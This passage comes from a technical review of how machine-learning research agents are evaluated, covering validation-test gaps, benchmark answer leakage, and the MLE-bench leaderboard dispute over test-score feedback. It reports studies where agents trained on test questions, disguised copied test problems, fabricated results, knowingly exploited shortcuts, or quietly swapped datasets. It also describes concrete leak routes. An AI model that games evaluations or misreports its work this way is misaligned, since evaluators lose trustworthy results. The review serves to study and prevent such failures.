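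The version without evolution starts each program from scratch and uses the selection set to pick the best. It ranked seven to nine points above the version that evolved its programs using self-reported scores, so misleading feedback may be worse than no feedback. However, each average has a standard error of about four points, so this comparison is uncertain. The main effect, the protocol's 15.0-point advantage at 24 hours, is clearer at about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of runs are independent.

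Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the protocol with gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, citing a graph of performance over time. They don't explain why the averages in their results table give larger gains, 71.8 − 56.8 = 15.0 and 76.0 − 56.3 = 19.7. The graph also has a line for AIRA2 when the final program is chosen using the search set. If the smaller figures refer to that line, choosing this way would lower AIRA2's score by 2.0 points at 24 hours and 1.3 at 72.

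The mismatch could also come from uneven averaging. Thirty competitions with three runs each make 90 runs, but the medal rates without the protocol are all multiples of 1/101. That row therefore seems to include 11 extra runs, which would give some competitions more weight than others. In both sets of figures, the protocol has a large effect that grows between 24 and 72 hours.

### Noise or memorization

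Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from these results that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from evaluation noise, not from memorization of the data. They use "noise" to cover lucky splits, scoring bugs and errors in reading a script's output, as well as chance variation in a score.

Their most direct test compares choosing the final program by its search score with choosing it by its score on an unseen selection set. Test performance kept improving under both methods, and the difference between them was small. If the search had been fitting programs to quirks of the search set, choosing by search score should have led to worse submissions as the run went on, and choosing by the selection set should have been clearly better. The average rank also rose between 24 and 72 hours in 24 of the 30 competitions, stayed at 100 in four and fell by about two points in the other two.

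The timing also supports their view. Memorization through repeated feedback should build up gradually, but the protocol had already added 16.5 points after three hours. Most of its benefit must come from fixing problems that appear early, such as incomparable or wrong scores.

Sample size is another reason to doubt that sampling noise was the main problem. Correct five-fold cross-validation scores a program on every labelled row, while AIRA2's search set contains only a tenth of them, which makes the standard error about three times as high. If the older agents had computed their scores correctly and consistently, the new protocol should have made comparisons noisier. It still helped a great deal, which suggests that the older scores had faults larger than sampling noise.

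Inconsistent splits could be one of those faults. Suppose two programs have true accuracies of about 80%, one is a percentage point better, and each validation set has 2,000 rows. If the programs use independent sets of rows, the worse one scores higher 21% of the time. If they use the same rows and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, this happens less than 1% of the time. The difference would be smaller for programs that use cross-validation, because they score the same rows even when their folds differ.

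Still, the experiment can't rule out that agents in earlier systems memorized their validation data. The agents' scripts had the validation answers and could use them to tune thresholds, decide when to stop training or weight the models in an ensemble. The new protocol fixed the splits, hid the answers, moved the scoring outside the agent and added a separate selection set, so it removed much of the noise and many of the opportunities to memorize at the same time. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the external scoring and fixed split while letting agents see the search set's answers. If performance then declined in long runs, memorization would be the likely cause.

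The comparison between the search set and the selection set is also limited, because both sets were used to choose among programs from the same search. If all the leading programs had adapted to the search set to a similar degree, using the selection set could not have identified a better one among them. The steady rise in test performance shows that any such adaptation did little harm, but does not rule it out.

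Part of the disagreement is about terms. When a program wins because of a lucky split, its validation score is higher than its average score on fresh data. Toledo and colleagues count that as overfitting, while Hambardzumyan and colleagues count it as noise. In either case, S − F is positive and the agent may submit the wrong program. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because consistent external scoring fixes bugs and incomparable splits, but a search that has adapted to its search set needs fresh data or less feedback.

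Even with the protocol, an oracle with access to the test scores would have ranked about four percentile points higher at 24 hours and slightly less than four points higher at 72 hours. As before, part of this difference is luck on the test set. There is good evidence that poor scoring caused most of the loss in performance in these agents.

The gap measured in these agents is much weaker evidence about longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU can test about 1 to 20 programs a day on demanding competitions. At that rate, eight GPUs would test 24 to 480 programs in 72 hours, far fewer than the roughly one million samples in a FunSearch run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

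### The gap in other research tasks

The gap can also be measured outside Kaggle competitions. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or training an image model with very few labels. In each task, the agent starts from a published codebase and tries to improve on an established method. All six agents used GPT-5.4, and each had three runs of 100 steps per task. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, the framework took the program with the highest validation score and evaluated it on the test set.

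Zou and colleagues measure improvement as a share of the metric's full range and count any score below the baseline as zero improvement. For example, an accuracy increase from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10. The absolute validation-test gap is the size of the difference between a program's improvements on the validation and test sets. The team also divided the tasks into nine where small code changes often helped and nine where improvements were rare.

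| Agent and its search method | Mean test improvement | Absolute gap, all tasks | Gap, frequent improvements | Gap, rare improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1, separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| AI Scientist v2, tree search in stages | 0.193 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| AIDE, greedy search with repairs | 0.178 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| AIRA, Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
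| Autoresearch, greedy search from one program | 0.192 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| OpenEvolve, evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.014 |

The gaps range from 13% of the mean test improvement for AI Scientist v2 to about 30% for AIRA and OpenEvolve. Autoresearch keeps any change that raises the validation score, however slightly. Where improvements were frequent, it had the highest mean test improvement of the six agents, 0.349, and its gap was 13% of that. Where they were rare, its test improvement was only 0.035 and its gap was about two thirds of that. Selection on noise would produce this pattern, because when there are fewer real improvements to find, a larger share of the accepted changes will have raised the validation score only by chance.

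An absolute gap can't confirm this explanation, because it counts differences in both directions. If one run does 0.04 better on validation than on test and another does 0.04 worse, the average absolute gap is 0.04, even though there is no overall tendency to overfit. The average signed gap, validation improvement minus test improvement, would be zero. Zou and colleagues define this signed gap and treat positive values as a sign of overfitting, but they publish no signed values for individual agents. They interpret a negative value as a sign that the test set is harder, but a larger improvement on the test set than on the validation set would more naturally suggest that the test set is easier.

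Setting negative improvements to zero can also hide overfitting. If a program gains 0.02 on validation and loses 0.05 on test, the reported gap is 0.02 instead of 0.07. A few tasks deliberately include a distribution shift, so some of the average gap may come from that shift rather than from overfitting. In one, a misleading link between a digit's color and its label reverses in the test images. Three other tasks have metrics with no natural worst value, so their improvements are on a different scale from the rest. The figures are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how much any one of them overfits.

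### Medal rates on MLE-bench by early 2026

A validation-test gap lowers an agent's medal rate but doesn't make it misleading, provided that the test score plays no part in choosing the submission. The grader scores one submission per run, and luck on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test score. Medal rates can therefore show real progress even when agents badly misjudge their own programs.

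Medal rates have risen quickly. On the official leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, AIDE had a medal rate of 17.1% across all 75 competitions in October 2024, and AIRA-dojo had 31.6% in May 2025. By mid-February 2026, two agents, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, had reached 61.3%, and another, Disarray, had reached 77.8%. These entries used models from late 2025 or earlier, so agents with newer models can probably do better.

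Better language models account for part of the increase. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIRA-dojo's medal rate was 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, on what appear to be the benchmark's high-complexity competitions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare AIRA2 with AIRA-dojo, its predecessor, which they list as a Gemini 3.0 system with a medal rate of 25.8% on their 30 competitions. But Toledo and colleagues had published the same figure for AIRA-dojo with OpenAI's older o3 model. If the figure comes from those runs, some of AIRA2's lead is due to its newer language model.

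The ranking of agents also depends on the measure. After 24 hours on the 30 competitions, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro earned medals in 72.2% of runs, compared with 78.9% for CobraAgent. But AIRA2 had a higher mean percentile rank (81.5 against 72.7) and earned gold in more runs (41.1% against 16.7%).

The leaderboard marks Disarray's 77.8% for known leakage, which means the agent's developers reported that it used leaked test labels. Entries without the mark may also involve leakage, because the mark depends on what developers disclose. The benchmark's list of known problems includes leaks in three of the 30 competitions on which Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2.

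## Answers that leak through files, code and training data

Leakage is any route by which information about held-out answers reaches a candidate, the agent or its developers. Scoring more rows reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of a leak. Comparing validation and test scores exposes a leak only if the leak affects one score more than the other. Leaked information that exists only in the validation data raises the validation score alone, but if it is also in the test files, both scores rise and the gap between them stays near zero.

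### Test answers in the task files

OpenAI keeps a public list of known problems with MLE-bench. In four of the 75 competitions, the agent can read test answers, or something close to them, in the files it receives.

| Competition | What gives the answers away | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture recognition | Data files for the test recordings | The files contain the test labels |
| Smartphone positioning | Log files for the test data | A perfect score is trivial |
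| Kidney segmentation | Description files for the test images | A nearly perfect score is trivial |
| Pizza requests | A field with the giver's username | A perfect score is trivial |

In the pizza competition, programs predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. Only a successful request has a known giver, so a program can predict the outcome by checking whether the giver's username field contains a name. OpenAI recommends dropping this competition.

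If an agent would otherwise earn no medals in these four competitions but uses the leaks to earn one in each, its medal rate rises by 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points. The benchmark's Lite set of 22 low-complexity competitions includes only one of the four, the pizza task, so an agent can gain at most 1/22 there, or 4.5 points. On the 30 competitions used to test AIRA2, three of which have leaks, the maximum gain is 10 points. Strong agents gain less because they would have earned some of these medals anyway. An agent with a 60% chance of a medal in each of the four without the leaks would gain 4 × 0.4/75, or 2.1 points.

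Even small gains can reorder the leaderboard. In February 2026, an agent called LoongFlow had a medal rate of 62.7%, and its developers reported that it used leaked labels. The best entries without such a report had 61.3%, and the difference of 1.3 points equals one competition out of 75. Disarray, the other entry with such a report, was 16.4 points ahead of the best entries without one. The four listed leaks can explain at most a third of that lead, so the rest must come from better modelling or from another route to the answers, such as using test scores to guide the search.

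OpenAI postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark because changing the tasks would invalidate earlier entries. Until then, it asks developers to include the faulty competitions in their totals. The entries come with grading reports, so readers can recompute the medal rates over the other 71 competitions.

Organisers can easily create such leaks by accident. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes several from Kaggle's history. In a competition on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers processed the files one class at a time and didn't reset the timestamps, so the timestamps revealed the labels. They had also computed the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background noise, which changed the averages very slightly, but enough to separate the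 two classes.

One way to look for leaks is to train a model only on things that should be irrelevant, such as file sizes, timestamps and row order. If the model beats chance, the files probably contain a leak. Searching for suspicious phrases is less reliable. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, includes a deliberately oversensitive scan of the files, model calls and event logs from each run. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and human readers found no real leak among them. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents also used for test cases they had made up. A phrase search can also miss real leaks, since a column of usernames looks like ordinary data.

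### Related rows on both sides of the split

MLE-bench's speech competition, where the task is to recognize short spoken words, has a subtler fault. OpenAI reports that its preparation script fails to keep the speakers in the test set separate from those in the training data, so a model can do well partly because it was trained on the same voices and microphones. It would probably do worse with new speakers, but only a validation split by speaker would reveal this. A random split has the same fault as the test set, so validation and test scores would agree.

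Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, isolated this effect with artificial data. In one of their tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise.

Here x is the row's list of features, and βᵀx is the part of the target that a model can learn from them. The offset b_e is the same for all rows of entity e and is unrelated to the features. The training set and the public test set contain the same entities, so a program can estimate the offset by averaging an entity's training targets. A hidden test set contains only new entities, whose offsets no program can predict.

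Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses the exact β but ignores the offsets has a root-mean-square error of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. With enough training rows for each entity, a program that also estimates the offsets has an error of about 1 on the public test set. For new entities, its error is again at least 3.2.

In a second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on both tasks. Two language models judged that the submitted programs exploited the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with shared entities and 72.5% of runs with near-copies. In the flagged runs, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden test set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher in the other runs. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference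 doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

People also make the mistake of putting rows from a shared source on both sides of the split. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found this to be one of the most common kinds of leakage in the scientific fields it covered, and a 2012 study by Kaufman and colleagues that found it in winning competition entries.

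Using an entity's history is sometimes legitimate. A shop that predicts what its existing customers will buy can use their past purchases, so its test set can include the same customers. A voice assistant for the general public needs a test set of people who aren't in the training data. The correct split depends on where people will use the model, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

### Preprocessing before the split

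Agents can also create leaks in their own scripts. Target encoding, a common technique, replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average answer among the rows in that category. The script should compute these averages from the training rows only. If it uses all the labelled rows and sets aside a validation set afterwards, each validation row's own answer becomes part of its features.

Suppose every label is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and each postcode has two rows. The average for a postcode is 0 if both labels are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0.5 if they differ. For half of the rows, the average is 0 or 1 and reveals the label. For the other half, the model has to guess. Its validation accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, although no model can beat 50% on new rows. With 10 rows per postcode the accuracy is 62%, and with 100 it is 54%. Adding more postcodes doesn't reduce the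 inflation, which depends on the number of rows in each one.

Scaling the features before the split is usually a milder mistake, because the mean and standard deviation then include the validation rows' features but not their answers.

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a Kaggle agent from Google with a built-in leakage checker. Before the agent runs a script, the checker extracts the code that prepares the data and uses a language model to check whether that code uses information it shouldn't have. If so, the checker rewrites the code and puts it back into the script. In one example, the original code filled in missing values with medians computed from the training and test rows together. The corrected version computed the medians from the training rows alone and then applied them to the test rows.

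Nam and colleagues also show what can happen without the checker. In a competition about passengers who vanish from a fictional spaceship, further refinement raised the agent's validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The agent had built features from the answer column, which the test rows don't have. Selection on noise would rarely do this much damage, so the leak is more like the scoring bug that reported a perfect log loss. This is only one competition, so it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

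The checker examines only the code that prepares the data, so it would miss overlapping speakers or a label hidden in a log file. Tools for human programmers, such as *LeakageDetector* (2025), a plugin for the PyCharm code editor that finds and corrects leaks in machine-learning code, have a similar focus. AIRA2's external scoring gives stronger protection against target-encoding leaks because the script never receives the answers it would need to average.

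### Competitions that models already know

Language models learn from the web, where Kaggle's datasets, discussions and winning solutions are posted. MLE-bench is especially exposed to leaks because most of its test sets come from Kaggle's public training data, whose labels can be downloaded. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows from Kaggle's Titanic dataset after seeing the first few.

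They ran two experiments to test whether such knowledge inflated medal rates. The first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they saw in training, so the team averaged the probabilities the model gave to each successive token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with how well the agent did.

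For the second experiment, the team rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them harder to recognize, for example by removing Kaggle's name and the competition's title. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.5% of runs with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points. The experiment rules out a large effect, but it could easily have missed one that accounted for a fifth of the medals. A model might also recognize a competition from its column names or its data, even if the description is unfamiliar.

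Chan and colleagues also compared every medal-winning submission with up to 50 public notebooks from the same competition and found no plagiarism. Their software looks for similar code, so it can miss an agent that reuses a winner's strategy in different code. They conclude that contamination had little effect on their results, but they don't claim the same for later models.

The effect may be larger with newer models. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested by 2025 had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets. This finding doesn't measure how much that knowledge raises scores, and the team has an interest in the conclusion because it argues for evaluating models on new competitions of the kind Kaggle runs. Still, the finding makes the GPT-4o results a weak basis for trusting the medal rates of agents built on later models.

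Knowing the winning method can improve an agent's predictions on fresh rows as well as on the test set, so comparing its results on the two would not reveal that knowledge. The score accurately measures the predictions but overestimates how well the agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved yet. A competition that starts after the model's training has ended is a fairer test of that ability. Sculley and colleagues propose an even stricter rule, which treats test data as leaked as soon as anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model.

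### Agents that look up answers or train on them

An agent can also find answers during a run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. The answer might be on a website, in a leftover file or in a codebase's version history, which can show how programmers later fixed the bug the agent is working on.

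CAISI used a language model to search its own evaluation logs for such cases, and people checked the successful ones. On a set of 40 computer-security challenges, it found three solutions that GPT-5 had looked up online and one that o3 had. On 498 software-repair tasks, it found two in which o3 had read a newer, corrected version of the code. The search may have missed some cases.

Rates are much higher when agents train models themselves. In each run of *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), an agent had ten hours and one GPU to improve the score of one of four small language models on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access and could run the evaluation script, but the rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data. Afterwards, another language model read the code from each run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

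In an extended round of testing, this judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Eight of its flags came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so if each flag is a separate run, the agent was flagged in two thirds of its HumanEval runs. Some agents trained their model directly on the benchmark's questions, and others wrote training examples aimed at the exact questions their model had failed. Rank and colleagues warn that the judge can miss contamination and can also flag clean runs.

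They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6% against Opus 4.6's 23.2%, and no flags.

Training on test material can greatly raise a score. Prasad and colleagues repeated the HumanEval task in a few small trials with a Claude agent. Under the original rules, a two-hour run reached 5.5%. They then removed the rules against particular kinds of cheating, including training on the test data. One two-hour run without those rules didn't cheat and reached 4.3%, while two others cheated and reached 86.0% and 99.4%. Several of the cheating runs in these trials trained on the test problems, but not necessarily all of them.

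Some agents bypass the measurement instead of using leaked answers. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asked agents to improve on the published results of 48 research papers and audited the code and logs for signs of fabrication, such as a fixed number in place of a measured result. It tested two models in two scaffolds, the software that prompts a model and runs its commands. One scaffold was standard, and the other was the team's own, which searches over many solutions.

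| Model and time limit | Runs flagged, standard scaffold | Runs flagged, search scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 47.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 10.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 9.4% | 0% |

Moukpe and colleagues didn't measure how often their audit misses fabrication or falsely reports it, so the zeros mean only that the audit detected no fabrication. They also didn't test which part of the search scaffold caused the difference. The audit isn't designed to find leaked data, and an agent that trained a real model on test answers could pass many of its checks.

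### Evidence of intent

A high score and a large gap don't show whether an agent used the answers by accident or on purpose. Rank and colleagues describe a case that looks accidental. One of their benchmarks, which tests function calling, is available online with a subset labelled "train" that contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on this subset, although it had noted in other runs that it should avoid test data. An agent can also pick up test questions indirectly, through a general training dataset that includes problems derived from the benchmark.

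In other runs, the code is evidence of intent. One agent loaded a full set of benchmark questions and wrote in a comment that it was repeating them to overfit. Another copied test problems and changed the function names but left the logic and test cases the same. Renaming the functions is stronger evidence of intent than training on the questions, because it doesn't improve the model's ability and makes the copying harder to detect.

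An agent's written reasoning can help, but an agent may know about a shortcut without knowing that it's illegitimate. Prasad and colleagues had a language model read the runs that both of their judges had flagged. For six of the seven agents, it found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of those runs. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its flagged runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the program anyway. The judges' definition of cheating also included ordinary optimization that happened to exploit the flaw, so the overall rates don't measure deliberate misconduct.

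To test whether stating the rule changes behavior, Prasad and colleagues ran half of their trials with an explicit warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. Across all three tasks, the warning reduced the share of flagged runs from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the decline. Its share fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, which suggests that some of its flagged runs without the warning reflected unclear instructions. The warning made little difference for most of the other agents.

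## Test scores used to steer the search

A test set estimates F, the average score on fresh instances, only if nobody uses its scores to make a choice. Suppose a developer has two equally good programs, grades both on the test set and submits the one that scores higher. Even though the developer never saw the answers, the submitted program's score includes the larger of two noise terms, as the winner's score on a search set does. The test set has become a selection set, and no untouched data is left to measure the gap.

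MLE-bench makes it easy to steer a search with test scores. Developers who use it have the test answers on their own machines, and OpenAI supplies a command that immediately grades any submission. Only the developers' own restraint prevents them from running that command inside the search loop.

### How much each kind of feedback reveals

An accuracy score on 2,000 rows can take 2,001 values, so it carries at most log₂(2,001), or about 11 bits, of information about the answers. A search that uses test accuracy as its fitness, the score it uses to choose which candidates to build on, can therefore receive up to about 1,100 bits over 100 candidates.

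An agent that learns only whether it has earned a medal, and stops at the first one, receives far less information. With a limit of 20 attempts, its run can end in 21 ways (a medal on any one of the attempts, or none), so it receives at most 4.4 bits. A team that completes three runs without feedback and reports the best one uses at most log₂(3), or 1.6 bits.

A search can inflate its score more when it gets more information about the test set. On 2,000 rows, the majority-vote attack gained about 5 accuracy points from 100 scores and about 15 from 1,000 scores. In the stopping case, the test set doesn't affect the candidates, so the earlier bound σ√(2 ln k) applies with k = 20. For programs with a true accuracy of 80%, the average inflation is then at most 2.2 points, compared with at most 1.3 points for the best of three runs.

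Medal rates can rise much more than this, because a medal depends on crossing a line. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 80% and bronze requires 81.5%. With 2,000 test rows, noise lifts a given candidate over the line about 5% of the time, so an agent that submits one program blindly has a 5% chance of a medal. An agent that grades 20 independent candidates and stops at the first medal has a chance of

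1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

With 50 attempts, the agent has a 92% chance of earning a medal, although none of its programs is any better. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance after 20 attempts is about 14%, still nearly three times the honest rate. These figures apply if the agent submits the candidate that earned the medal. It would gain less if it used the medal only as a signal to stop and then submitted the program with the best validation score.

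Choosing the best of several whole runs raises the score modestly. OpenAI asks for the average of at least three runs. MLEvolve, one of the leading agents in February 2026, had a standard error of 1.33 points over three runs, so its individual runs have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Reporting only the best of three would add about two points. Picking the best run separately for each competition would add much more, because an agent with a 50% chance of a medal in one run has an 87.5% chance of at least one in three.

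Developers can also change the list of tasks after seeing the results. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) submitted a single run with medals in 20 of 22 competitions. The list replaces the taxi-fare competition, which is in OpenAI's Lite set, with the fictional-spaceship competition, which isn't. Orze won gold in the spaceship task but no medal in the taxi task. Its developers blame the taxi result on a grader that inverted the score. They may be right, but on OpenAI's list the recorded result is 19 of 22, or 86.4%.

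### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

Baidu's FM-Agent joined the leaderboard in October 2025 with a medal rate of 43.6%. In the thread where GZL11 (2025) submitted the results, a maintainer asked why all three runs had the same medal rate on the high-complexity competitions. The team answered that the agent had won medals in the same five competitions each time. Nobody in the thread asked where the agent's feedback came from. The identical rates are weak evidence of anything, since PiEvolve and other entries also had rates that did not vary between runs on those competitions.

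The use of test scores in search became an issue in February 2026, when *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) reported a medal rate of 62.7% for LoongFlow. A commenter pointed to published code that graded every candidate against the test answers, and said that LoongFlow used this score as its fitness measure. The commenter called this equivalent to training on the test set and proposed a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track for such agents.

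The same commenter wrote that test feedback "effectively eliminates the possibility of overfitting". More accurately, it prevents anyone from noticing overfitting, because a program that fits quirks of the test rows gets a high test score and there are no other rows on which it could do worse.

A second commenter objected that nobody could check entries for the same practice without public code. The maintainer replied that source code wasn't mandatory, and added LoongFlow to the leaderboard on 20 February. OpenAI at first kept both LoongFlow and Disarray, the agent at 77.8%, in the main table and marked them for known leakage. That mark doesn't distinguish answers exposed in task files from test scores used as feedback, and the objection to LoongFlow was about feedback. In March, the maintainers moved both agents to a separate table. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*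 dates the change to 23 March.

It is less clear what Disarray did. Its developers reported using test-set feedback, but they had published neither code nor a paper by late March. According to Machine Heart, whose article strongly favors Baidu, Disarray received yes-or-no feedback from the private test set and also used outside data. The article cites an error of exactly zero in the smartphone-positioning competition, but the agent could also have achieved that score by using the competition's leaked log files.

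Disarray's lead over MLEvolve was 10.6 points on the low-complexity competitions, 14.9 on the medium ones and 28.9 on the high ones. Test feedback added 9 to 17 points in Toledo and colleagues' oracle experiments on the low-complexity set, so it could account for Disarray's whole lead on those competitions. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the harder ones. Disarray also combined four language models, which could explain part of its lead.

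By 26 March, another participant had examined the published code and papers behind the other entries, and argued that at least two agents still in the main table also used the test set. One was FM-Agent, whose latest version was then in first place with 64.4%. According to this participant, the only MLE-bench evaluator in FM-Agent's public code graded each candidate on the test set and computed its fitness as

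1/(1 + e^(−score)) + medal bonus,

with a bonus of 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so any candidate with a medal outranks every candidate without one. For example, an accuracy of 90% without a medal gives a fitness of 0.71, while 91% with bronze gives 1.71.

The FM-Agent team had said that its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. Machine Heart also writes that the 64.4% result involved no private feedback, but offers no code or logs as evidence. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung, a developer of a competing agent, noted that the linked code belonged to FM-Agent's first version, not the one submitted later. If the participant read the code correctly, it is good evidence that the team had built a version that could search on test scores, but it doesn't prove that the run behind the 64.4% result did so.

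The other agent was KAPSO, from the company Leeroo, with a medal rate of 50.7%. The participant found that KAPSO's code graded every valid submission on the test set and ended the run once one had earned a medal. KAPSO's developers disclose this stopping rule in their paper, so the disagreement is about whether the main table should allow it. How much a run benefited depends on how many submissions it graded and how it chose the final one.

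### Separate tables or one table

The participant mainly complained that the maintainers had penalized honesty. Of 28 entries in the main table, the participant counted 15 with a complete public implementation, 8 with partial material and 5 with neither code nor a paper. The maintainers treated entries they couldn't check as compliant and moved teams that had disclosed test feedback out of the main table, so a team that wanted to be listed there was better off publishing little. The participant proposed a single table with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback. The participant estimated that the teams' hardware differed up to sevenfold in computing power, and argued that no experiment had shown test feedback to matter more than hardware.

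Toledo and colleagues measured the effect of test feedback but did not compare it with the effect of hardware. Hardware also matters, since AIRA2 performed better with eight GPUs than with one. But that improvement was measured in percentile rank rather than medals, so the two results don't show which advantage is larger.

Separate tables are justified whether extra computing power or test feedback raises scores more. An agent with more computing power can find a better program, which should also do better on new rows. Test feedback can raise the score without improving the program, and a reader can't tell from a tick in a column how much to subtract. A hospital that wants a model for next year's patients can buy more GPUs, but it can't get scores on those patients in advance.

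The complaint about honesty still stands, because a separate table works only if someone can tell which entries belong in it. BenMyoung's thread on CobraAgent shows how hard that is. The team said it had chosen submissions by cross-validation alone. MLE-bench's format checker reports no score, but a commenter found that CobraAgent had replaced it with one that ran the full grading command, which prints the score and the medal thresholds.

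The team replied that its software discarded this output and passed on only whether the file was valid. Outsiders couldn't confirm this because the program that executed the command wasn't public. Each run called the checker from a few to more than 20 times.

The team also said it had logged the grader's output, which helped with debugging early in development. This opens another route for feedback, because developers can read test scores between runs and keep the agent designs that do well. The test set then shapes the agent even though the agent never has access to a score during a run. The thread doesn't show that CobraAgent's developers did this, but any team that evaluates many versions of an agent on the same 75 competitions runs this risk.

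OpenAI paused new submissions on 24 April 2026 while it prepared new criteria. Orze's entry of 14 May, submitted during the pause, includes a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set during its runs. That wording covers fitness scores and stopping signals, but not what developers learn between runs or which completed runs they report. A declaration also can't settle the claims about earlier entries. Organisers could settle such questions more reliably by running the agents themselves or by limiting how much feedback a grader returns.

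### Selection inside automated research systems

An agent can select on test scores even if its developers never intended it to. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper. They invented a task so that the underlying language models couldn't have seen it in training. Each instance is a sequence of colored shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the correct label is accept or reject.

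Both systems score their own experiments to decide which ones to develop or report. To see whether test results influenced this choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. Each condition had 200 trials.

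| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | AI Scientist v2, original results | AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

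A system that ignored test results would have made nearly the same choices in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 instead picked the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time. The reversal creates strange candidates, and a careful researcher might also distrust one that does very well on validation data and badly on test data. The right response would be to look for a bug, not to report the program with the highest test score. The experiment doesn't measure how much selecting on test scores inflates results in normal projects, where validation and test rankings mostly agree.

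Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems used the test answers directly. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so that even a program that knew the hidden rule would score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the flipped labels. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs exceeded this limit, by one point. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs also exceeded it, and three of those reached 100%.

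The team found no use of test answers in any of these runs. The systems had evaluated their programs on a subset of the data or on new data they had generated, which presumably had no flipped labels. Some of the papers didn't mention the change. A perfect score on a substitute dataset is at least as misleading as one obtained from test answers, and comparing it with the system's own validation score might not reveal the problem.

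Both systems also chose benchmarks poorly, but for different reasons. Each had to pick four of 20 randomly named datasets, listed in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best known score for each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, up from 18.0%. It may have treated a high published score as a sign of a good benchmark, but its papers would still report results on easier problems.

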